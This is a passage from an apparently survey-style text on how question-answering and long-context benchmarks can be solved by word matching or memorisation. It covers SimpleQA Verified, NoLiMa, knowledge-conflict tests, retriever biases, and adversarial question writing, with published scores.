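Most of the repeated questions are easy to spot. For example, Natural Questions has the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Of 100 repeats that the team examined, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 were looser paraphrases and 5 took more understanding to recognise. In one of the hardest pairs, the answer to both questions is the island of Lindisfarne, but one question mentions two saints who lived there and the other mentions a monastery and a folk-rock band of the same name.

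With so many repeats, a program can answer some questions correctly without a passage. Lewis and colleagues wrote one that finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns its answer. This is also surface matching, but it compares two questions instead of a question and a passage. One version measured similarity with TF-IDF and the other with a neural network.

The table compares both versions with four trained systems on Natural Questions. FiD and DPR search Wikipedia before answering. T5-11B (from Roberts and colleagues) and the smaller BART are closed-book models, which answer without consulting any text. All figures are exact match scores.

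| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest question (network) | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearest question (TF-IDF) | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The better lookup program matched BART on Natural Questions and beat it on TriviaQA, by 28.9 to 26.7. BART almost never gave a right answer that wasn't in its training set.

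One can work out how much the repeats contribute to a headline score by multiplying each group's share of the test by the score on that group. On Natural Questions, 32.5 percent of questions are repeats, another 31.1 percent repeat only the answer (63.6 minus 32.5), and 36.4 percent repeat neither. For FiD:

0.325 × 71.3 + 0.311 × 48.3 + 0.364 × 34.5 = 23.2 + 15.0 + 12.6 = 50.8

The calculated score of 50.8 is slightly below the published 51.4, probably because the share of repeated questions comes from a sample. Repeated questions account for 23.2 of the 50.8 points, or 46 percent. The same calculation gives 71 percent for T5-11B and 86 percent for BART.

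Not all of those points come from memory. FiD can look up every answer in Wikipedia, yet its score falls by half between the first group and the last. People tend to ask repeatedly about famous things, which are also easier to find. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer among the questions that repeat nothing. Separating memory from difficulty would require retraining each system without the repeated questions and scoring it again on the same test.

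### Changing the answer in the passage

Overlap counts describe the benchmark, but they can't show whether a model that has a passage takes its answer from the passage or from memory. For that, the two have to disagree. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts in three steps:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly from the original passage and whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number.
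2. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, picked at random from the same dataset.
3. Ask again, and record whether the model gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

In their example, the question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" and the researchers change "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany. A model will then output "Taiwan" if it takes its answer from the passage, or "Germany" if it relies on memory.

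They summarise the results as a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30. The ratio is 20/70, or 29 percent, because it leaves out the 30 other answers, some of which may also come from memory. For instance, one altered passage named "Hodgson" instead of the Houston Astros as the winner of baseball's American League. The model answered "the astros", which exact match did not count as the original answer.

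Longpre and colleagues trained a T5 model on Natural Questions, then tested it on passages in which they had replaced the original answer with a different one. Among the cases where the model gave either answer, it gave the original 29.5 percent of the time on training questions and 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers were in the training set, but only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers were not. Larger models relied on memory more. As size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the share of original answers rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent on both groups of questions whose answers were in the training set.

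The model may have had no remembered answer to give on those questions, so the 1.5 percent doesn't necessarily mean that it trusted the passage more. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio is uninformative when a model may never have known the original answer. The first step of the test doesn't rule this out, because a model can get the original answer right by reading it in the passage. It would be better to ask each question without a passage first and keep only those the model can answer.

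How much a model relies on memory also depends on how it was trained. The T5 model learned from passages supplied by a search program, some of which did not contain the answer. The worse the search results in training, the higher the memorisation ratio. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that FiD, which learns from many passages at once, had ratios below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on TriviaQA.

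A low ratio shows that the model took its answer from the passage, but not that it understood the passage. The substitute has the same answer type as the original and the same words around it, so a pattern-matching program should pick it just as readily. Longpre and colleagues also tested an extractive model, and its ratio was close to zero because it could only copy from a passage that no longer contained the original answer. For at least 15 percent of the questions it had previously got right, it gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute. Awkward substitutions may explain part of that, since human graders found the expected answer in 82 percent of the altered passages they checked, compared with 91 percent of the originals.

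A high ratio is not always a fault, because a reader who knows some history would suspect a mistake in a passage about war with Taiwan in 1917. When the researchers replaced a date or number with a name, which usually made the sentence nonsensical, the T5 model kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on questions similar to its training data. Anyone testing a current language model this way should therefore instruct it to answer according to the passage, even where the passage seems wrong.

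Yun and colleagues ran a related test in 2026, using questions they had rewritten with invented facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86 percent of its exact match score on these questions, so it could take most of its answers from the text when it could not rely on memory.

### SimpleQA and its verified version

Some benchmarks measure memory on purpose. OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), gives the model no passage to read. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time and that someone could have found by the end of 2023. The question writers saw responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. A second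 person then answered each question independently, and the team discarded the question if the two answers differed.

As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues estimated from the disagreements that about 3 percent of the benchmark was faulty, usually because a question was ambiguous or reputable sources contradicted each other.

A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, called an F-score, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Unlike SQuAD's F1, it counts whole questions. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 44.8.

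Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that the benchmark was repetitive. For example, 119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing:

- 1,231 that shared a source page with another question
- 431 that were too similar to another question
- 809 whose sources included websites that restrict how AI companies use their content
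- 637 to balance the topics and answer types
- 145 that were ambiguous or whose sources disagreed
- 73 to make the remaining set harder

They also allowed a range of accepted answers for numerical questions. For a question about the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282, and the new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

At several stages, they chose questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, which may disadvantage those models and closely related ones. The average score across 13 models was about the same as on the original benchmark, but GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4's by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 4.4.

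Scores have risen quickly since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on the verified version rose from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026, DeepSeek published these figures with the release of its V4 Pro model:

| Model | SimpleQA Verified (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3 |
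| GLM-5.1 | 38.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9 |

These differences may not be entirely due to knowledge, because models vary in how willing they are to guess. In the 2025 tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 got 19.2 percent of all questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3 percent, but Claude attempted only about a third of them. On the questions each model attempted, they were almost equally accurate, at 54.1 and 55.9 percent. Claude may have attempted mainly the questions it found easier, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that the two models knew the same amount.

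To reduce this problem, Epoch AI has told models since August 2026 that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about the research group's own tests. The models it retested declined an average of under 1 percent of questions, down from 15 percent.

SimpleQA supplies no text, so a model without web access can answer correctly only from memory or by guessing, and a guess is unlikely to give an exact date of birth. Models with search tools score almost perfectly on the verified version, but it no longer tests memory when they can look up the answers.

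Even when a model has no tools, a right answer doesn't show whether it remembers the fact or the test question, because anyone can download the questions and answers. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen them in training. A private test reduces this risk. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes one called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 unpublished questions and allows no tools.

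A wrong answer is ambiguous too, since the model may never have seen the fact. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a Google benchmark, FACTS Parametric, that addresses this by using only questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. A model has probably seen those facts, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a failure of recall.

### Checking a benchmark for remembered answers

The easiest check on a reading benchmark is to ask the questions without their passages. If a model answers 60 percent correctly, memory and lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers could together explain up to 60 percentage points of its score with the passages. Changing the answers in the passages can help show whether the model uses the passages even when it could answer from memory.

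This check can also miss answers the model has memorized. When models were not encouraged to guess, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of SimpleQA Verified questions, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Epoch AI. A model may also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Telling the model to guess and asking each question several times is therefore safer. Even then, a passage might prompt a model to recall an answer that the question alone would not.

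Another check uses facts newer than the model's training data, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did with Wikipedia text from September 2026. The model can't have memorised the question or the fact. But recent articles contain many old facts, so the answer itself has to be new, not just the text around it. A model can also guess some new facts from old patterns, such as the usual month of an annual event. The questions no longer work as a check once developers train models on more recent data.

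New questions also can't directly show how much memory contributed to a score on an old benchmark. A model may do worse on them because the new text is harder or less familiar, as Miller and colleagues' tests on Reddit posts and product reviews showed.

The most direct check is to search a model's training data for the benchmark, but this is possible only when that data is public, as it is for OLMo. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases. In the three benchmarks that Lewis and colleagues studied, it would have missed all of the repeated questions, which made up roughly 30 percent of the test questions. A looser search finds more repeats but also returns false matches, so people have to check the results.

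Finding a question in the training data doesn't prove that the model remembers it, or that remembering it explains the result under study. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that exposure to a benchmark's texts did not explain why models still did well after words were deleted. Finding no trace of the question doesn't rule out memorization either, because the model may have learned the fact from a text that states it in completely different words.

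## Searching long documents without shared words

A program looking for the sentence that contains the answer in a SQuAD passage has to choose from about five. Language models now accept inputs of hundreds of thousands of words, so they can have to choose from thousands of sentences. A few words shared between the question and the right sentence help more as the text gets longer, and researchers have tested how well models search without them.

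The usual test of this kind of search is called a needle in a haystack. The tester plants one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text, the haystack, and asks a question that only the needle answers. The best-known version is Greg Kamradt's, from 2023. Suppose the tester hides "The Tarnbeck Bridge opened in 1932" in a novel and asks when the Tarnbeck Bridge opened. "Tarnbeck" occurs nowhere else in the book, so a word processor's search box would find the sentence. A model that passes this test may be able to do little more than match words.

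### NoLiMa

In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) measured how much help of this kind various long-text benchmarks give by calculating the share of each question's words that also occur in the text needed to answer it. The average was 0.91 for Kamradt's test and 0.57 for the needle tests in RULER, a popular successor. A benchmark of questions about long documents had the highest figure, 0.97, but that means little because they compared each question with the whole document, and a long document contains most ordinary words.

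The figure for the paper's own benchmark, NoLiMa, is 0.07. One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To connect the two, a model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. In a two-step version, the question is who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model also has to use the fact that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles rely on common sense, such as that a vegan can't eat fish.

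The haystacks are random snippets from ten books. The team removed sentences with words too similar to those in the questions and anything that might count as another right answer. The 58 question-needle pairs, five haystacks and 26 needle positions make 7,540 tests per model at each length.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Lengths are in tokens, the units of text that models process, averaging about four characters each in English. The base score measures performance on texts of up to 1,000 tokens. The effective length is the longest text on which a model scores at least 85 percent of its base score.

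| Model | Year | Base score | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 | 16,000 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 | 8,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (no reasoning) | 2025 | 94.4 | 68.2 | 48.4 | – | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 | – | 2,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 | – | 2,000 |
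| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 87.5 | 61.7 | 29.8 | – | 4,000 |
| Command R+ | 2024 | 90.9 | 39.5 | 7.4 | – | under 1,000 |

The main experiment covered 13 models, most of them from 2024. At 32,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half their base score, although all 13 accept at least 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 2,000 tokens on NoLiMa, compared with 32,000 on RULER.

### Putting the shared words back

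These scores alone don't show that the lack of shared words caused the decline, because long inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when it has found the right text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) added about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text to 1,000 exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of the questions word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percent. Similarly, a model might find the needle in NoLiMa but fail to connect the opera house with Dresden.

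Modarressi and colleagues tested this by restoring some of the shared words. When the question named the Semper Opera House itself, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5 percent at 32,000 tokens. That version requires no inference, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. A multiple-choice version separates them better by keeping the original question but listing four names, one from the needle and three from elsewhere in the haystack. The model can then look up each name instead of considering every sentence. The model's score at 32,000 tokens rose from 56.2 to 93.1 percent on one-step questions and from 25.9 to 87.2 percent on two-step questions. Guessing would give only 25 percent, so the model could usually make the inference in a long text, and most of its earlier failures were probably failures to find the needle.

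Words shared with the question can lower performance when they appear away from the needle. When the team added a sentence such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper" well away from the needle, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. The distractors that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD passages offered the model a false answer, but this sentence names no character that the model could give as an answer. It seems to lower performance by drawing the model's attention away from the needle.

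Reasoning before answering helped, but models still scored poorly on long documents. When Llama 3.3 70B first wrote up to three sentences of reasoning, its score on two-step questions at 32,000 tokens rose from 25.9 to 34.3 percent. On the ten hardest pairs of questions and needles, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from a base score of 99.9 percent to 31.1 percent at 32,000 tokens. That may understate o1's ability, because the team limited its reasoning and answer to a combined 1,536 tokens.

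Labels can partly make up for the lack of shared words. In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) had a language model tag parts of the haystack by category and explained the categories in the prompt. At 32,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 45.6 to 52.4 percent. But the researchers took the categories from NoLiMa's own list of keywords, and someone searching an unfamiliar document would not have such a list.

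### Up to a million characters

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) extended NoLiMa to a million characters, or between 200,000 and 250,000 tokens. They numbered the lines and required models to cite the ones that supported each answer. For example, line 1,284 of one text states that Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-step question is who can't eat fish-based meals, and the two-step question is who can't eat brandade, a dish made with salted cod.

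The table shows how many of 16 answers were correct, whether or not the citation was. A dash means the text was too long for the model.

| Model | One step, 100,000 characters | One step, 1 million | Two steps, 100,000 | Two steps, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | – | 14 | – |
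| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | – | 14 | – |
| GPT-4o | 14 | – | 9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| o3-mini | 12 | – | 8 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 7 | – | 3 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13 | – | 2 | – |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did about as well with a million characters as with 100,000, so language models need not decline as steeply as the 2024 models did. The other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched GPT-5 on two-step questions at 100,000 characters but got only 8 of 16 right at 500,000.

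Sixteen tests are too few to rank models with similar scores. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 72 to 99 percent for 15 correct answers out of 16, and from 10 to 49 percent for 4 out of 16. Gemini 3 Flash is clearly better than GLM-5.2 at a million characters, but the difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 could be due to chance.

The test is also easier than the original NoLiMa. Banerjee and colleagues used only the needles about vegan and lactose-intolerant characters. At 500,000 characters, which is close to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o correctly answered 94 percent of the one-step questions and 88 percent of the two-step ones when it didn't have to cite lines. On the full NoLiMa, it scored 56 percent at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5's scores might therefore be lower on the full set too.

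The instructions may have lowered the scores of some of the weaker models. The prompt told models to answer only from the text, and to reply "NA" if the text didn't contain the answer. But the text never says that brandade contains fish, so a model that followed the instructions strictly had reason to reply "NA". At 10,000 characters, GPT-OSS-120B got 8 of the 16 two-step questions right with an ordinary prompt and only 1 with this prompt.

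### The strongest models of 2026

The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Banerjee and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only on questions about research papers. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of 512,000 tokens. They nearly reached the maximum score on tasks that require finding a stated fact, but these tasks came from RULER and another benchmark, HELMET, whose questions share many words with the relevant text. The models did much worse when they had to compute an answer from the whole input, such as where a ball ends up after a long series of cup swaps.

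Developers rarely publish results that would fill this gap. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) examined the documentation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. It found no scores for the released models on Kamradt's test or RULER, though GLM-5.1's developer reported results for a smaller stand-in model.

Small models still have trouble searching long documents when the question shares few words with the relevant passage. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7 percent on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 percent at 32,000. Its score on another question-answering task fell only from 86.4 to 77.0 percent over the same range. Qwen3-4B's score on NoLiMa fell from 30.6 to 4.0 percent.

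### When the text contradicts common knowledge

Banerjee and colleagues also planted a second sentence that supplied the missing fact, for example that brandade is a fish dish. In another version, the second sentence was false, for example that falafel contains minced lamb or that black coffee contains milk. A reader relying only on the text would conclude that a vegan can't eat falafel.

The models' average accuracy was 76.2 percent with the true sentences and 69.2 percent with the false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points, GLM-5.2 lost 7, and only Gemini 3 Flash lost none. The share of answers that were correct and cited both sentences fell from 49.9 to 44.0 percent.

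Rejecting the false statement counts as an error only because the prompt told models to rely on the text. The two versions also ask about different foods and drinks, which could explain some of the difference.

### Search engines that compare meanings

In open-domain question answering, a search program picks out the passages that the model sees. BM25 and TF-IDF do this by shared words. Newer search programs use a neural network to turn the question and each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of how close a question vector q is to a passage vector d is the cosine of the angle between them:

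similarity(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In principle, comparing vectors this way lets a search for "Dresden" find a sentence about the Semper Opera House.

Banerjee and colleagues ranked every line of their haystacks this way. They then counted how much top-ranked text a model would have to receive to be sure of getting the evidence for every question:

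| Length of haystack (characters) | One-step questions (characters needed) | Two-step questions (characters needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 350 | 1,956 |
| 100,000 | 2,452 | 20,567 |
| 500,000 | 11,548 | 99,519 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,910 | 202,412 |

For two-step questions, the amount stays at about 20 percent of the haystack. The search program doesn't get worse at ranking as the text grows, but the amount is still large when the text is very long. The hardest question determines each figure, so most questions would need less.

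Comparing meanings with vectors was only slightly better than matching words with BM25 on the two-step questions. In one haystack of a million characters, vectors needed 217,152 characters and BM25 needed 265,785. Adding a reranker, a slower model that rescores the lines for relevance to the question, cut this to 21,372. On one-step questions, the reranker put the right line first at every length. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the search method, not just the missing words.

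Vector search can still depend on wording. When Banerjee and colleagues changed "mentioned that he has been vegan for years" to "mentioned being vegan for years", the sentence's vector moved slightly closer to the question's for most of the names they tried.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, studied such preferences more systematically. They wrote questions from facts in Wikipedia articles and made pairs of texts that differed in one respect. Both texts usually contained the answer, so a good search program should have scored them about equally. Instead, the programs preferred texts that:

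- spelled a name exactly as the question did
- were short
- put the answer near the beginning
- repeated the name from the question

The researchers then tested whether these preferences could outweigh the presence of an answer. One question asks who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first text repeats the game's name and says that it received mixed reviews. The second says that Ubisoft published it, but surrounds that sentence with unrelated ones about a Nigerian town. Eight search programs chose the text with the answer in only 0.4 to 8.0 percent of 250 such pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. A search engine wouldn't normally encounter a text like the second, so these percentages don't estimate everyday failure rates, but they show that a matching name can influence a program's choice more than an answer does.

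A benchmark that combines search with reading can hide this problem or make the wrong part of the system appear responsible. Banerjee and colleagues tested vector search on questions that each require two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82 percent of questions, but all of them for only 19 percent. A model that answers these questions wrongly may not have received all the evidence it needed.

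### What a cited line adds

Requiring a citation helps to show whether a model had evidence for its answer and could point to it. In another test on the news articles, Banerjee and colleagues gave models every article they needed plus 20 others. GPT-5 answered 86 percent of 50 questions correctly, but only 28 percent of its responses were correct and cited all the required lines. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 82 and 8 percent.

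A missing citation doesn't prove that the model didn't use the evidence, though. On the brandade questions with the fact supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the person 65 percent of the time and the sentence about the food or drink only 21 percent. It may have left out the second sentence because its training data already covered what brandade is. In the news articles, the same fact may also appear on a line that the answer key doesn't list.

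Asking for citations can also change the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 68 percent of the news questions right without citations, 14 points fewer than with them. On a larger set of these questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored lower with citations, getting 54 percent right compared with 75 percent without them. A score with citations therefore doesn't directly measure how the model behaves without them.

Even a correct citation doesn't show how the model reached its answer. When the text contains only the sentence about Stuart, the rest of the reasoning depends on what the model knows about brandade, and it has no line to cite for that. The model could also choose the answer first and then look for a line to support it. That would be easy in NoLiMa, where the character's name appears nowhere else in the haystack, so a search for "Stuart" would find the right line.

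A matching program could also cite its sources. If asked when the Tarnbeck Bridge opened, it would return 1932 and correctly cite the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Tao's group removed the evidence for each step and asked again. Doing the same with the cited line wouldn't reveal that the program only matches words, because its answer depends on that line.

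## Repairing a benchmark that can be solved by matching

Most of the shortcuts described so far entered the benchmarks while people were writing the questions, so the simplest repair is to change what the writers can see.

### Hiding the passage from the question writers

Question writers can't copy a passage's wording if they haven't read it. The questions in NewsQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions come from people who didn't have the passage in front of them. For NarrativeQA and DuoRC, the question writers saw a different text about the same events, as Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) describe in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*.

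This reduces word overlap much more in some benchmarks than in others. Matching words finds the right sentence much less often in NewsQA than in SQuAD, but the effect on Natural Questions seems smaller. For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues read 100 questions from each of several benchmarks and found that the passage stated the answer almost in the question's own words for 57 percent of the SQuAD questions and 42 percent of those from Natural Questions. With samples that small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 percentage points.

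The drawback is that the text often doesn't answer the question. This happened with 9.5 percent of the questions written for NewsQA. Asai and Choi (2020) report in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* that it happens with half of the training questions in Natural Questions and 60 percent of those in TyDi QA, a similar benchmark in 11 languages. Some of these questions are faulty or mislabeled. One asks which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, but none did. Another asks who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*, and the annotator marked it as unanswerable although the article names Vivica A. Fox.

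A model can also learn which questions are likely to have no answer. Asai and Choi trained one to predict this from the question alone. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 58.9 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| Question only | 72.7 | 70.2 | 63.0 |
| Question and text | 82.5 | 79.4 | 94.1 |

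Asai and Choi were surprised that the question-only model did so poorly on SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions were written by crowdworkers. But it beat the top row by 12 to 14 points on all three benchmarks, so a question's wording reveals about as much about whether it can be answered in each. In Natural Questions, many of the unanswerable questions that can be identified by their wording are search queries that aren't really questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language".

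Real queries are also hard for reasons that have little to do with understanding a sentence. ETC, one of the best systems in early 2021, had an F1 of 57.4 on the short answers in Natural Questions, about the same as a single human annotator (57.5). When Asai and Choi gave ETC the right paragraph and told it what kind of answer to expect, if any, its F1 rose to 68.3. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore mean that a system has trouble finding the paragraph or deciding whether to answer.

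### Adding questions with a plausible wrong answer

In the first version of SQuAD, every question has an answer in the paragraph, so a model can pick the best match without checking that it answers the question. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write up to five questions per paragraph that were impossible to answer from the paragraph alone. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, which also had to contain a wrong answer of the type the question asked for.

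One paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a program that looks for the name of a law near the question's words may return the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

The best model the team tested had an F1 of 85.8 on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on the new version, while the human score fell only from 91.2 to 89.5. A model that declined every question would have scored 48.9 on the new version. When a program, rather than human writers, created the unanswerable questions by swapping names, numbers and antonyms, the best model scored 89.6.

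However, the writers left new clues, such as the word "never", which Sen and Saffari found mostly in unanswerable questions.

Models can also learn to decline too readily. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading*, added distractors to the passages for answerable questions, much as Jia and Liang had done. In one example, the passage says that the Colorado River is to the east, the question asks which body of water is to the east, and the distractor names one to the west. Such distractors made a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 2.0 switch from a right answer to "no answer" on 20.5 percent of the questions. Its F1 fell by 27 points, compared with 21 for a RoBERTa model trained on the original SQuAD.

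When the researchers prevented the first copy from declining to answer, it lost only 16 points. Training on unanswerable questions had apparently made it better at rejecting the distractor, but the distractor often led it to predict that the passage had no answer.

### Writing questions that a running model gets wrong

Question writers may not know which questions are easy for a model. Benchmark designers can show them by running a model during the writing process and accepting only the questions it gets wrong.

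For *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers wrote questions that involve adding, counting, sorting or comparing, and could submit only those that the BiDAF model failed to answer. One passage says that James Douglas married before 1543 and inherited his father-in-law's title in 1553. The question asks how many years passed between the two events. BiDAF answered "1553", a number from the right part of the passage, but the reference answer is 10.

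The best existing system had an F1 of 32.7 on DROP's 96,567 questions, compared with 96.4 for experts. Part of that gap comes from the answer format. Two-thirds of the answers are numbers, and many, like the 10 in this example, don't appear in the passage. A system that can only copy text can't give them, however well it reads. The team built a model that could also count, add and subtract, and it scored 47.0.

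For *Quoref* (2019), Dasigi, Liu and colleagues asked for questions that require working out whom or what an expression such as "he" or "the bird" refers to. Writers had to come up with questions that a copy of BERT trained on SQuAD answered incorrectly. That copy's score of zero on the finished benchmark results from this requirement and doesn't measure difficulty. After training on Quoref's own questions, BERT had an F1 of 66.4, compared with 93.4 for people.

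The team suggests that BERT may have had an ability that SQuAD never required, but BERT had also learned a new shortcut. The answer was the first or most frequently mentioned name in the passage for 51 percent of the questions BERT got right and 12 percent of those it got wrong. A later study, *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), produced a sample of similar questions with fewer such biases, and the best Quoref models did considerably worse on it.

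Bartolo and colleagues tested the method itself. They kept SQuAD's format and collected three sets of 12,000 questions, each with a different model in the loop. For each question, the writer marked the answer in the passage and the model gave its own. If the F1 score between the two answers was above 40 percent, the writer had to try again. The table shows F1 scores. The retrained copy has the same design and training data as the model in the loop, but a different random starting point and order of examples.

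| Model in the loop | Its score on SQuAD | Its score on the new questions | Retrained copy | RoBERTa trained on SQuAD | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 5.5 | 21.3 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 5.3 | 29.4 | 43.5 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 5.9 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 73.7 |

The procedure reduced word matching. The passage almost repeated the question in 57 percent of the SQuAD sample but only 8 percent of the sample written against BiDAF. Fewer answers were names, dates or numbers, so matching on answer type also helped less.

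But retraining alone recovered 16 to 24 points, so some of the questions exploited quirks of one trained model. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models at once to reduce this effect. The questions also quickly become easier for newer models. RoBERTa, without training on any of them, scored 64.3 on the set written against BiDAF, only 14 points below people.

The team removed 12 to 17 percent of the questions in the validation and test sets because none of three other people gave an answer that matched the writer's. The share removed was highest when the writers had to beat RoBERTa, so a designer who skips this check may mistake unclear questions for difficult ones.

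### Does the passage or the method make a question harder?

A designer might instead choose harder texts. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) used 4,340 multiple-choice questions written about passages from seven sources, including children's stories and exams for graduate and law schools. For half of the questions, the writers tried to make a model called UnifiedQA answer wrongly. The researchers measured difficulty as the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight other models, using only questions whose answers people agreed on.

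The passages made little difference. The children's stories produced the largest gap, 21.1 points, compared with 14.8 for the graduate exams. The gap had almost no correlation with passage length (0.01) or reading level (−0.08). One reason may be that people also make more mistakes on difficult texts, which narrows the gap.

The collection method mattered much more:

| | Ordinary writing (%) | Writing against UnifiedQA (%) |
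|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| UnifiedQA | 75.9 | 29.0 |
| Eight other models | 85.2 | 70.5 |
| Gap between people and the eight models | 8.8 | 21.5 |

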